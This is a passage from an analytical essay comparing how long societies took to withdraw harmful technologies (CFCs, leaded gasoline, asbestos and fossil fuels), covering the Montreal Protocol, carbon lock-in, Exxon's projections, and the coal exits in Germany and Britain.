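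The Fund is still operating, mostly to help countries give up the chemicals that replaced CFCs. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that the Fund received a record $965 million for 2024–2026. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimated that it would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for the next three years. In November 2026, governments agreed on $695 million, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). If that figure is right, they have cut its funding by more than a quarter while its work is expanding.

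Members also agreed to stop trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and to stop importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Without these rules, a factory could have moved to a non-member country and sold its products back to members. The rules put more pressure on non-members as more countries joined. A country that exported refrigerators could ignore a treaty with five small members, but not one that put its sales in Europe, Japan and the United States at risk. Arthur's increasing returns now favoured leaving the old technology, since each new member gave the remaining countries more reason to join, and eventually every country did.

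For a few uses, a deadline could have led to deaths. Most asthma inhalers of the 1980s used CFCs to deliver the drug, and changing the propellant meant reformulating the medicine, testing it on patients and getting it approved. The treaty let governments request a limited amount of CFCs each year for uses that were essential to health, safety or the functioning of society and had no feasible substitute. American patients later paid more for inhalers because the new ones were patented, while the old ones had cheap generic versions.

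### The chemicals in between

The treaty's members also accepted substitutes they knew were imperfect. HCFCs resemble CFCs but contain hydrogen, which makes most of their molecules break down before they reach the ozone layer. A typical HCFC does about 5 to 10 percent as much damage to ozone as the same weight of CFC-11. Some HCFCs could also be used in existing equipment with few changes. In 1992 the members set a separate schedule for phasing out HCFCs. For developing countries it runs until 2030, with a small allowance for servicing after that.

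HFCs contain no chlorine and do not damage ozone, but many of them warm the climate over a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 commits countries to cutting their use by about 80 percent by 2047. KT Press reports that full compliance could prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

People also installed large amounts of equipment that depended on each substitute. VietnamPlus cites an estimate that equipment in Vietnam held about 49,000 tonnes of HCFCs and HFCs in 2024, which would warm the climate as much as 85 million tonnes of carbon dioxide if it all escaped. Accepting these chemicals was probably still a good decision, because waiting for a perfect refrigerant would have kept CFCs in production for longer, and the damage from those CFCs would have lasted most of a century.

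### Why the withdrawal was fast

DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, supplied about a quarter of the world's output but got only about 2 percent of its revenue from them, while the Ethyl Corporation had been created to sell lead for gasoline. This difference mattered more to the faster withdrawal of CFCs than the small number of companies making them. Having few producers did make the treaty easier to enforce, because governments could police production at a small number of plants and did not have to inspect every refrigerator. But for decades even fewer companies made tetraethyl lead, and leaded gasoline lasted much longer. Concentration helps a government that has decided to act, but it also makes it easier for an industry to organise against action.

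The dates only partly support a more cynical explanation, that DuPont wanted a ban so it could sell expensive substitutes. DuPont looked for substitutes in the late 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely and nobody would pay several times the price for a chemical that did the same job. It resumed the work in 1986 and that September supported international limits. Yet on 4 March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later a NASA-organised scientific panel reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere, and within the month DuPont said it would stop making CFCs.

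DuPont was therefore interested in substitutes mostly because CFCs might be regulated, but once it had invested in them, it had good reason to want its competitors to face the same ban. The larger refiners had done the same with lead. DuPont did not capture the whole market, because a large share of former CFC users switched to butane, water or other alternatives that it did not control.

EPA estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country acted, it estimated benefits of about $1.4 trillion. These totals assume that CFC use would otherwise have grown for decades, and they include deaths as late as 2165. EPA's asbestos analysis stopped counting at 2000, and the same cutoff would have removed most of the benefits of protecting ozone too. But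 the benefits could be fifty times smaller and still exceed the costs.

These figures help explain why the United States pushed for a treaty even though its administration generally disliked regulation. They explain less about Europe, where people also get skin cancer but governments resisted until shortly before the agreement. Favourable figures were also not enough to produce action, since EPA had considered limits on the remaining uses in 1980 and then dropped the idea.

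The shock of the ozone hole, which many people credit for the Montreal treaty, explains the treaty's 1987 terms much less well than it explains the next five years, when governments went from halving CFC use to ending it. The hole drew public attention to a subject that had become rather technical, but negotiators in Montreal knew that scientists had not yet established its cause, and they based the 50 percent cut mainly on global models that did not predict a hole. Without the hole there might still have been a treaty, but probably a weaker and slower one.

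Companies did little work on replacements for CFCs in refrigeration between about 1980 and 1986. Once they expected a ban, they needed roughly eight to ten years to develop, test and install the new chemicals. Technical dependence therefore explains perhaps half of the 21-and-a-half-year delay, and the rest went on disputes over the science and waiting for governments to act. This is a rough estimate, because some research from the 1970s helped later, and chemists might have worked more slowly without the threat of a deadline.

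### Smuggling in the 1990s

Owners of older cars still wanted CFC-12 after 1995, because converting an air conditioner usually cost hundreds of dollars. Supplies were limited, and a federal tax on the gas had risen from $1.37 a pound in 1990 to $5.35 in 1995. Factories in Russia and in developing countries could still make it cheaply. Smugglers brought in thousands of tonnes a year, often with papers that described new gas as recycled, because recycled gas was legal to import. Customs officials in Miami ranked CFC-12 second to illegal drugs among the port's contraband.

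The smuggling trade shrank as people scrapped the cars that used CFCs. Donor countries also paid Russia to close its CFC plants, which it did in 2000. Smuggling kept some equipment running on newly made CFCs for longer than the treaty intended, but the smuggled amount was never more than a small fraction of industry's output in the 1980s.

### The CFC-11 that should not have existed

In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air had fallen only about half as fast since 2012 as in the decade before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Leaks from old equipment should have been declining, so someone was probably making new CFC-11.

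EIA investigators then found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted to using CFC-11 and said it was cheaper than the legal HCFC, which China was restricting under the next phase-out. In 2019 other scientists used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase in emissions, or somewhat more, to eastern China, particularly Shandong and Hebei provinces. China raided factories and tightened inspections, and by 2019 world emissions had fallen back to about their level before 2012.

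The foam makers used CFC-11 because it was cheap and they did not expect to be caught. They had no technical need for it, since most of their competitors managed without it. Atmospheric measurements exposed them when government reports had not, but this took about six years, and monitoring stations still cover some industrial regions poorly. Some of the illegal gas is still inside the foam and will leak out over decades.

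### Old equipment and the recovery of ozone

Older foam has the same problem. IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025) reports that banned chemicals are still escaping from building insulation and landfills. Recovering gas from a refrigerator is fairly simple if somebody collects the refrigerator, but removing it from wall insulation usually costs far more than anyone will pay.

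Another growing source is the chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products. The treaty exempts them because its members expected only about 0.5 percent to escape and thought the practice would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes an April 2026 study which found that this use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 percent escapes. If emissions continue at this rate, they could delay the recovery of ozone outside the polar regions by 6 to 11 years. Much of this gas is used to make HFCs and fluorinated plastics, so the exemption now covers a larger industry than it was written for.

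Even so, ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way from their peak around 2000 to their level before the hole appeared. The decline is slow because CFC-11 stays in the atmosphere for about 50 years on average and CFC-12 for about 100. If all emissions stopped today, more than a third of the CFC-11 and about 60 percent of the CFC-12 would still be there in 50 years.

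The size of the hole in a single year is weak evidence of this trend, because it depends heavily on the weather. The 2025 hole was small, missing 36.7 million tons of ozone at its worst, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010 (World Meteorological Organization bulletin, 2026). In 2026 an unusually strong ring of polar winds produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of records. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) quotes a NASA researcher's estimate that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine levels had been the same as in 2000.

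An international panel of scientists assesses the ozone layer's recovery for the treaty's members every four years. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the 2022 assessment projected a return to 1980 ozone levels by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if countries kept to their policies. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Meanwhile, people will continue to get skin cancers from the extra ultraviolet light. In 2001 the European Environment Agency expected some thousands of additional cases over the following fifty years among people who were then children.

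## Fossil fuels: long-lived plant and the institutions around it

The withdrawal lag for fossil fuels cannot be measured yet, because their main use has not ended. American scientists warned their president about carbon dioxide in 1965, nine years before the first warning about CFCs. Half a century later, *Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues, 2016) reported that coal, oil and gas still supplied roughly 80 percent of the world's energy.

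### When people knew

Guy Callendar, a British engineer, argued in 1938 that carbon dioxide from burning fuel was already warming the climate, but expected the warming to do more good than harm. The 1965 report of the President's Science Advisory Committee is a better candidate for the first credible warning. The report drew on several years of measurements showing that carbon dioxide was building up in the air. The committee expected about 25 percent more of it by 2000, which could markedly change the climate. The actual increase was about 15 percent.

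In 1979 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney reviewed the available climate models and estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The oceans absorb heat slowly, so much of the warming would arrive decades after the emissions that caused it. The report's foreword warned that a wait-and-see policy might mean waiting until it was too late.

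Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess climate research. In 1995 it concluded that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. 1995 is therefore a reasonable date for broad scientific acceptance, although most climate scientists had probably accepted the basic physics by the time of the Charney report.

### Exxon's projections

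At least one oil company understood the problem about as well as the government's scientists did. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) reviewed 32 internal company documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists, and found 16 global temperature projections from between 1977 and 2003. Twelve came from models the company's scientists had built or run, mostly with academic colleagues, and the other four from outside research they had passed along.

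The study compared each projection with the temperatures recorded up to 2019. Ten of the 16 matched the observed trend within the statistical uncertainty. Twelve matched after the study adjusted for projections that had assumed too much or too little greenhouse gas. Some documents contained several projections for different emissions levels, and counting each set once gives ten matches out of 12. Depending on the method, 63 to 83 percent of the projections were accurate. On average they predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, the same as independent models within the margin of error.

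The study also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its errors with those of a forecast of no warming. A perfect projection scores 100 percent, and one no better than the no-warming forecast scores zero. The company's own models averaged 72 percent. The projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent.

The company described the science differently in public. Its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote in 2000 that science could not yet confirm that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming. His successor, Rex Tillerson, still called the main causes of climate change uncertain in 2013.

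Two of the study's three authors have given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell oil company shares. This is a reason for caution about their account of the company's motives, but other researchers can check the temperature comparison against public records.

The study is less useful for explaining why governments were slow to act. Exxon's projections were about as good as those academics were publishing at the time, and five of the 12 documents containing them were published papers, so governments did not need the company's files to know about the danger. The doubts Exxon expressed in public may still have delayed action by confusing voters, but the study doesn't estimate by how long.

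### Technologies and institutions that grow together

Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, argued that a large technology and the organisations around it grow together and come to support each other. He called the combination a "techno-institutional complex". In electricity, a regulator approves a new power station to meet demand. The larger system makes power cheaper and more reliable, so people buy more appliances, demand rises again, and the regulator approves another station. Similarly, taxes on fuel pay for new roads, which encourage people to drive more, and the extra driving brings in more fuel tax.

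Both loops can operate without anyone hiding anything or fighting a rival technology. A regulator who has to prevent blackouts will usually prefer a kind of plant that engineers know well. Established companies pay for most new investment out of their own earnings, which tends to favour the technology that earned the money. Unruh cites an estimate that American companies funded nearly 90 percent of their investment this way between 1952 and 1995.

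Unruh thought the complex could delay the replacement of fossil fuels but not prevent it. He acknowledged that his account is a description, not a model, so it cannot predict how long the delay will last.

Seto and colleagues divide carbon lock-in into three types, based on whether the obstacle is equipment, institutions or behaviour. The first type includes a lot of equipment that burns little or no fuel itself, such as gas pipelines. A pipeline is worth very little if the buildings it supplies switch to electric heating, so its owner has nearly as much reason as the gas producer to oppose the switch.

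Institutional lock-in is more deliberate. Seto and colleagues think people usually design institutions to favour themselves and to be hard to change, whereas an inefficient standard can emerge by accident, as QWERTY may have done. Companies that profit from the existing rules can spend some of the profit defending them, and the rules then bring in more profit.

Behavioural lock-in works largely through habit. Someone who has driven to work for years no longer compares the car with the bus each morning. In one experiment, drivers who received a free bus pass for a month were still taking the bus more often a month after it expired. But the evidence for such schemes is weak. Reviewers of 77 studies on changing how people travel judged fewer than a fifth to be methodologically strong, and only half of those found that people drove less.

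### Adding up committed emissions

Researchers can measure the lock-in from equipment by estimating its committed emissions, the carbon dioxide that existing plant will emit if it runs for its expected remaining life. They multiply each plant's yearly emissions by the years it has left and add up the results. Here is the calculation for three hypothetical power plants, with emissions in millions of tonnes:

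| Plant | Age | Emissions per year | Total if plants last 30 years | Total if plants last 40 years | Total if plants last 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New coal | 10 | 4 | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Old coal | 35 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Gas | 20 | 1.5 | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| **All three** | | **9.5** | **95** | **170** | **360** |

The two coal plants pollute equally today, but if both last 40 years, the newer one has six times the committed emissions. The total depends heavily on the assumed lifetime. Seto and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's existing power plants would emit 98 billion tonnes if each lasted 20 years, 307 billion if each lasted 40, and 578 billion if each lasted 60. The word "committed" is slightly misleading, since owners can close a plant early or run it less.

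Steven Davis, Ken Caldeira and Damon Matthews made the first global estimate of this kind in 2010, covering vehicles, factories and buildings as well as power plants. They put committed emissions at 496 gigatonnes, which would have kept warming to about 1.3°C, and concluded that the most dangerous sources of emissions had not yet been built.

Many of those sources have been built since. *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) repeated the calculation for equipment in place at the end of 2018 and got 658 gigatonnes. Power plants then planned or under construction would add another 188 gigatonnes. Davis and Caldeira also worked on this study, so it is more of an update than an independent check.

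China accounted for 41 percent of the emissions from existing equipment, largely because its plants were young. Its coal plants were 11 years old on average, compared with nearly 40 in the United States.

These totals can be compared with the remaining carbon budget, which is the carbon dioxide that people can still emit with a given chance of keeping warming below a given level. *The atlas of unburnable oil for supply-side climate policies* (2024) gives the budget from 2020, for an even chance, as 500 gigatonnes for 1.5°C and 1,350 for 2°C. The world emits about 42 gigatonnes a year. In late 2025 the Global Carbon Project, an international group of researchers, estimated that 170 gigatonnes remained for 1.5°C and 1,055 for 2°C.

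The IPCC's 2022 assessment put committed emissions at about 660 gigatonnes for existing equipment and 850 including planned power plants, almost the same as Tong and colleagues had found. The existing equipment has already emitted part of the 660, so only the remainder counts against a budget that starts in 2026. Even if it has emitted 250 gigatonnes, about 400 remain, more than twice the budget for 1.5°C, and that leaves out everything built since 2018.

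Staying below 1.5°C would therefore mean closing a lot of equipment early or removing carbon dioxide from the air on a very large scale. The 2°C budget allows existing equipment to run to the end of its normal life but leaves little room for new equipment of the same kind, so staying below 2°C depends mainly on what people build next.

Closing a plant early makes it a stranded asset, one that loses its value before the end of its expected life. Seto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of loss. If a plant needs 20 years to repay its construction cost and closes after 12, its owner loses part of the original investment. If it closes after 30, the owner loses only future profit. Most American coal plants have already repaid their construction cost, while many Chinese and Indian plants have not.

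### Which equipment is hardest to displace

A plant's committed emissions don't measure how hard it would be for a government to close. *Assessing carbon lock-in* (Erickson, 2015) ranked equipment by four measures: how long it lasts, how much it will emit beyond what a 2°C path allows, what carbon price would make early replacement worthwhile, and how much market share the technology would gain if the world stayed on a high-carbon path. Market share is a rough stand-in for political and social support, which is hard to measure directly.

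The carbon price works like the charge in the earlier example of the dirty plant, but per tonne of carbon dioxide. These are the results for the three largest sources:

| Equipment | Excess emissions from building in 2015–2030 (gigatonnes) | Carbon price needed for early replacement (dollars a tonne) |
|---|---|---|
| Coal power plants | 200 | About 30 |
| Gas power plants | 25 | About 20 |
| Gasoline and diesel cars | 14 | Over 1,000 |

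Replacing cars early is an expensive way to cut emissions because each car emits so little. If it costs an extra $2,500 a year and cuts annual emissions by two tonnes, each tonne avoided costs $1,250. It is much cheaper to wait until the owner needs a new car and make sure that one is clean.

Erickson nevertheless considered coal plants among the greatest risks because of their number and long lives. Tong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the value of the equipment. Power stations and factories accounted for over three-quarters of committed emissions but only about $5 trillion of the $22 trillion in equipment. They represented roughly $10 of equipment per tonne of committed emissions, compared with over $200 for vehicles.

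These rankings measure the cost to society, so a coal plant that ranks as cheap to replace can still be very hard to close. Thirty dollars a tonne was more than most countries charged for emissions in 2015, and many still charge nothing.

### What keeps a plant open

Debt is one reason fossil fuel plants stay open. Banks usually lend to a power plant on the assumption that it will sell electricity for 15 or 20 years. In many American states, a regulated utility also recovers the cost of a plant from its customers over several decades, with a return on the part they haven't yet paid. If the plant closes early, regulators have to decide whether customers must keep paying for it. The money has been spent whether or not the plant closes, but keeping it open avoids that dispute.

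Long contracts have a similar effect. Some Asian governments signed contracts of 25 years or more that pay a coal plant for being available, whether or not anyone uses its power. The buyer then saves only the fuel cost by switching to solar, so even very cheap solar may not be worth buying.

Subsidies lower the price of the fuel itself. Unruh cited an estimate that they totaled $200 billion a year worldwide in the 1990s. The International Monetary Fund put direct subsidies at $1.3 trillion for 2022, when many governments were shielding households from a jump in energy prices. Such subsidies are hard to remove because voters' bills rise immediately.

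Governments that order a closure may also face compensation claims. In 2019 the Netherlands banned burning coal for electricity from 2030, although three large coal plants had opened there only a few years before. The German company RWE, which owned one of them, claimed €1.4 billion under a treaty that protects foreign investment in energy. A Dutch court ruled in 2022 that the state owed the plants' owners nothing, and RWE later dropped its treaty claim. But a government with less money for lawyers might well have softened the ban, even though the companies built the plants about two decades after the IPCC's 1995 report.

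### Germany's coal exit

Germany has paid more openly than most countries to end its use of coal. In 2018 the government set up a commission representing industry, unions, environmental groups and coal regions. The commission recommended in January 2019 that coal power end by 2038 at the latest, and parliament made this law in July 2020. Germany then had roughly 40 gigawatts of coal power capacity, and the law allowed 30 at the end of 2022, 17 in 2030 and none after 2038.

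The law treated the two kinds of coal plant differently. Owners of plants burning hard coal, which is mostly imported, bid the payment they would accept to close. In the first auction, the government paid €317 million to close 4.8 gigawatts of capacity, or about €66,000 per megawatt. One winner was Moorburg, a large plant in Hamburg that had opened only in 2015 and cost about €3 billion. Its owner accepted a small fraction of that sum, so it evidently expected very little future profit from the plant.

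Lignite, or brown coal, comes from open mines beside the plants that burn it, so closing a plant also closes a mine. The German government negotiated with the two main owners instead of holding an auction, and agreed to pay RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion. Critics objected that rising carbon prices would have closed many of these plants anyway. The price in Europe's emissions market rose from about €6 a tonne in 2017 to over €80 in 2023. Lignite plants emit about a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so the 2023 price added roughly €80 to the cost of each megawatt-hour.

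The coal regions are to receive the largest sum, up to €40 billion by 2038, for railways, research institutes and new industry. That is up to €2 million for each of the about 20,000 jobs directly in lignite when the commission reported, though much of the money will benefit other people, and other local jobs depended on the mines. The government committed about nine times as much to the regions as to the lignite companies, which suggests that regional politics was a bigger obstacle than the owners' sunk costs.

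Other political choices slowed the exit. Germany closed its last nuclear plants in April 2023, which prolonged its need for coal. It also let a new coal plant, Datteln 4, start up in 2020 against the commission's advice, partly because stopping it would have meant compensating the owner. When Russia cut off gas supplies in 2022, the government brought some coal plants back from reserve. But that October it agreed with RWE to end coal power in the Rhineland by 2030, eight years earlier than planned.

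Coal's share of German electricity production fell from about 42 percent in 2015 to a little over 20 percent in 2024. The law set a final date and reassured the regions, but wind, solar and the carbon price probably did more to reduce coal burning.

### Where coal gave way

Britain phased out coal power faster and with far less compensation. Coal supplied about 39 percent of its electricity in 2012 and 7 percent in 2017. The last plant, Ratcliffe-on-Soar in Nottinghamshire, closed on 30 September 2024, 142 years after the country's first public coal-fired power station opened in London.

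From 2013 the British government charged power stations a carbon tax on top of the European carbon price, and by 2015 it had raised the tax to £18 a tonne. Britain already had gas plants with spare capacity, so a modest tax was enough to make them cheaper to run than coal plants. Most of the coal plants dated from the 1960s and 1970s and needed expensive filters to meet European pollution rules, and a plant is cheapest to close just before such an overhaul. Britain is good evidence that a country can close an old fleet quickly, but weaker evidence about a young fleet like China's. Gas also replaced much of the coal power at first, so the country was still burning a fossil fuel.

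The falling cost of clean power is broader evidence against lasting lock-in. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that between 2010 and 2024, electricity from new large solar plants became about 90 percent cheaper and the cost of battery storage fell by 93 percent. Once a new clean plant costs less to build and run than an old fossil-fuel plant costs just to run, the owner saves money by switching, even without a carbon price.

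In 2023 the research group Energy Innovation compared 210 American coal plants with new wind or solar farms nearby, and calculated that all but one cost more to run than to replace. The comparison included generous tax credits, which Congress has since cut back, and a solar farm without batteries cannot supply power at night. Regulated prices and long contracts also protected the plants, so cost alone did not decide when they closed.

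Cheap solar has not stopped new coal plants. China began building about 95 gigawatts of coal capacity in 2024, the most in almost a decade, while also installing more solar than any other country. Seto and colleagues report that every 6 gigawatts of new coal plant commits about one gigatonne of emissions, so that year's projects would commit about 16 gigatonnes. The total may be much lower, because China now pays many coal plants to stand by as backup for wind and solar. The owners of those plants still have a reason to want them used.

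### Data centres and old power plants

American electricity demand hardly grew for about 15 years after 2005, so utilities could close old coal plants without replacing all of their output. Demand is now growing again, partly because of data centres. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a McKinsey projection that the world's data centres will need 171 to 219 gigawatts by 2030, up from about 60 in 2023, with AI accounting for around 70 percent. Such forecasts are uncertain, partly because developers often approach several utilities about the same project.

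An old power plant becomes more valuable when demand for electricity grows faster than anyone can build new plants. New gas turbines and grid connections take years to get, while a coal plant that is due to close is already connected and mostly paid for.

The effect is clearest in the prices paid by PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, including northern Virginia, home to the world's largest cluster of data centres. PJM pays owners to keep their plants available. The price for most of its area was $29 per megawatt per day for the year beginning June 2024, $270 for the next year and $329 for the year beginning June 2026. A plant credited with 1,000 megawatts would receive about $11 million, $99 million and $120 million in those years. PJM's independent market monitor attributed most of the increase to data centres, though PJM had also changed how it rates the reliability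 of plants.

Some utilities have postponed closures for the same reason. In July 2025 Georgia's regulators approved a plan that keeps several coal and gas units running into the mid-2030s, although their owners had expected to retire them by the end of 2028. Georgia Power, the state's main utility, expected data centres to account for most of its growth in demand.

Other plants stayed open because the federal government ordered them to. In May 2025 the Department of Energy used emergency powers to stop the J. H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan from closing, eight days before its planned closure. Neither its owner nor the grid operator had asked for the order. Keeping the plant open had cost a net $80 million by the end of September. In December the department issued similar orders for coal plants in Washington State, Indiana and Colorado, which postponed their retirement until at least 2026.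 The Colorado unit had already broken down, so its owners would have to repair it before it could run.

The department cited rising demand, including from AI, as a reason to keep plants open, but the administration had also promised to support the coal industry, so not every postponed closure should be attributed to data centres. American coal power rose by about 13 percent in 2025, but much of that increase was due to more expensive natural gas.

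New gas plants could add more emissions than late coal closures. In Pennsylvania, developers plan to build up to 4.5 gigawatts of gas generation for data centres at Homer City, where a coal plant closed in 2023. Seto and colleagues estimate committed emissions of one gigatonne for every 12 gigawatts of gas plant, so this site would commit about 375 million tonnes if built in full. A coal unit that emits 3 million tonnes a year would add 21 million tonnes by staying open seven years longer than planned.

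## How the delays compare and what caused them

The main uses of leaded gasoline and CFCs in the United States and of asbestos in Britain ended within four years of one another. The first warnings came much further apart, so the delays from warning to withdrawal range from 22 to 101 years.

| | Leaded gasoline, United States | Asbestos, Britain | CFCs, United States | Coal power, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
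| First credible warning | 1925 | 1898 | 1974 | 1965 |
| Broad scientific acceptance | About 1980 | 1930 (scarring), about 1964 (cancers) | 1988 | 1995 |
| First binding restriction | 1973 | 1931 | 1978 | 2020 |
| End of main use | 1996 | 1999 | 1996 | 2038 at the latest |
| End of residual use | Not yet (small aircraft) | Not yet (old buildings) | Not yet (old equipment) | Unknown |
| **Years from warning to restriction** | 48 | 33 | 4 | 55 |
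| **Years from warning to end of main use** | 71 | 101 | 22 | 73 (planned) |
| **Years from acceptance to end of main use** | About 16 | 69 or about 35 | 8 | 43 (planned) |

German law sets an end date for coal power, but fossil fuels as a whole have none. By 2026, 61 years had passed since American scientists warned their president about carbon dioxide.

The dates of acceptance are the least certain. For lead, 1980 is a compromise between the National Academy's sceptical 1972 report and the much stronger studies published by 1983.

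The United States restricted both leaded gasoline and CFCs before most scientists accepted the harm, so governments don't always wait for a consensus. Britain's 1931 rules on factory dust did little to end the use of asbestos, and 68 years passed before the final ban.

### Moving the starting date

The United States ended sales of leaded gasoline in 1996, 71 years after Henderson's 1925 warning and 31 years after Patterson published his evidence that modern lead levels were unnatural. Counting from Patterson's paper in 1965 leaves out the four decades in which Kehoe's industry-funded research went almost unchallenged.

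The length of the asbestos delay also depends on the starting date and the type of asbestos. The European Environment Agency's *In conclusion* dates the discovery of asbestosis to 1906–1929, of asbestos lung cancer to 1955 and of mesothelioma to 1960. The British delay is 44 years if counted from the lung cancer date and 39 if counted from the mesothelioma date. For blue asbestos, the type in Wagner's mesothelioma cases, the delay from 1960 is only about 25 years, because Britain banned it in the mid-1980s.

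With these later starting dates, the lags are 22 years for CFCs, 31 for leaded gasoline and 39 for asbestos. Most of the difference between CFCs and the two older products therefore comes from the decades before the 1960s. When Henderson and Deane gave their warnings, hardly any government had an agency that could ban a product for harming the public, and the US Environmental Protection Agency didn't open until 1970. The nearly identical end dates suggest that the growth of environmental law mattered at least as much as anything specific to lead or asbestos.

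Three cases can't prove this, and the dates would be different for other countries. Algeria's service stations sold leaded gasoline until July 2021, 96 years after Henderson's warning, according to Koretsky and Stegmaier's *Technologies in Decline*. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. Gee (2012), in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings about Environment & Health Hazards*, cites an estimate that a Dutch ban 28 years earlier, in 1965, would have prevented 34,000 of the 56,000 asbestos deaths expected there between 1969 and 2030, or about 60 percent.

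### Comparing uses of one substance

The effect of dependence on these delays is easier to see by comparing two uses of the same substance in the same country, because the science, the producers and the regulator are the same for both. Whole technologies differ in too many other ways for a comparison of their delays to isolate that effect.

American companies had to stop using CFCs in most spray cans by the end of 1978, but could use them in new refrigerators until the end of 1995. For about six years of that 17-year gap, companies did little work on substitutes. That leaves about 11 years of delay to attribute to dependence on equipment and the lack of a ready substitute.

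Leaded aviation fuel is still on sale 30 years after the ban on leaded fuel for cars. Small planes need high-octane fuel more than cars do, but they burn far less fuel, so regulators had less to gain by hurrying. The planes' greater dependence on leaded fuel therefore explains only part of the delay.

Most American users of asbestos gave it up without a ban, while some chlorine makers have until 2036 to stop using it. These chlorine makers clearly depend on asbestos, but they use a tiny fraction of what Americans once did. Their dependence can't explain why builders were still buying hundreds of thousands of tons a year in the early 1970s.

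### Five causes of delay

A long lag could have five causes: dependence, real scientific uncertainty, doubt created by industry, missing substitutes, and regulators who lack the power or the will to act. The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* points out that science can be insufficient, misinterpreted, or ignored. Only insufficient science counts as real uncertainty.

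For leaded gasoline, weak regulation is the best-supported cause of the early delay. In 1926 the Public Health Service could only recommend a limit, and nobody in government pursued the search for other additives. Technical dependence on lead grew later. From the late 1930s on, an orderly withdrawal might have taken 10 to 15 years, allowing time for refineries to build equipment and most motorists to replace their cars. The actual withdrawal took about 22 years from the first national limits, including time lost to lawsuits and postponements. Technical dependence therefore explains between a seventh and a third of the 71 years. Because the companies that sold lead paid for nearly all the research, it is impossible to separate real uncertainty from doubt the industry created, or to know what independent scientists would have found by 1940.

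People kept blaming asbestos disease on conditions that no longer existed. Gee quotes a Dr Murray, who told a British government inquiry in 1906 that factories now took considerable trouble to keep workers from inhaling the dust, so the disease was less likely than before. Manufacturers could say the same after Doll's study in 1955. The European Environment Agency considers this a general problem, because by the time scientists confirm a harm, the technology has usually changed and people assume the new version is safe. If a disease takes thirty years to appear, disproving that assumption takes about as long.

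Some of the mistakes about asbestos were probably honest. The epidemiologist Julian Peto later called it a "stupid mistake" to have concentrated on factory workers, when the people who installed asbestos were at greater risk. In June 1967 the medical journal *The Lancet* still described it as "ludicrous to outlaw this valuable and often irreplaceable material". The quotation doesn't show whether doctors came to believe this on their own or because manufacturers had told them so for years.

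The journal was also partly wrong about substitutes, as the later spread of other materials showed. More substitutes might have existed by 1967 if asbestos had cost more. Gee argues that its price left out the costs of disease and removal, and that this held back competing materials. A lack of substitutes can therefore result from weak regulation as well as cause delay. The same thing happened with refrigerants around 1980, when DuPont largely stopped looking for a replacement that nobody would have to buy.

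Dependence on CFCs and the lack of substitutes account for perhaps half of the delay in restricting them. Real scientific uncertainty and political resistance account for the rest. The resistance was clearest in Europe, which was slow to act on spray cans.

Dependence and a lack of substitutes explain more of the delay for fossil fuels than for the other three technologies. Before about 2010, replacing most coal, oil and gas would have been expensive even for a determined government. Britain's move away from coal shows how quickly a modest carbon tax can work once an alternative is available. But carbon taxes in the 1990s might have made solar panels and batteries cheap sooner, so clean energy may have stayed expensive partly because governments didn't act earlier.

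Dependence also affects how much evidence people demand. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill argued in 1965 that "relatively slight evidence" should be enough to stop giving a drug to pregnant women, and "fair evidence" enough to remove a probable carcinogen from a workplace. He wanted "very strong evidence" before a government interfered with people's smoking, diets or household fuel. This is sensible, because a mistaken restriction does more harm when people rely on the product. But it means the same evidence can be enough to restrict one product but not another, so some delays that seem to be caused by scientific uncertainty are caused by dependence.

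### Industry-made doubt

Two well-known books argue that industry deliberately prolonged such uncertainty. Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner's *Deceit and Denial* (2002) covers lead and vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic. Its best evidence comes from company files, many of which came out in lawsuits. In the early 1970s American manufacturers learned from European research that vinyl chloride caused cancer in rats, and agreed to keep the results confidential. In January 1974 the manufacturer B.F. Goodrich disclosed that several of its workers had died of a rare liver cancer. By October the government had issued a rule cutting the workplace limit from 500 parts per million to 1. Such a quick response suggests that secrecy had been holding regulation back. Exxon's secrecy about its projections did less to delay regulation, because governments could read equally good ones in scientific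 journals.

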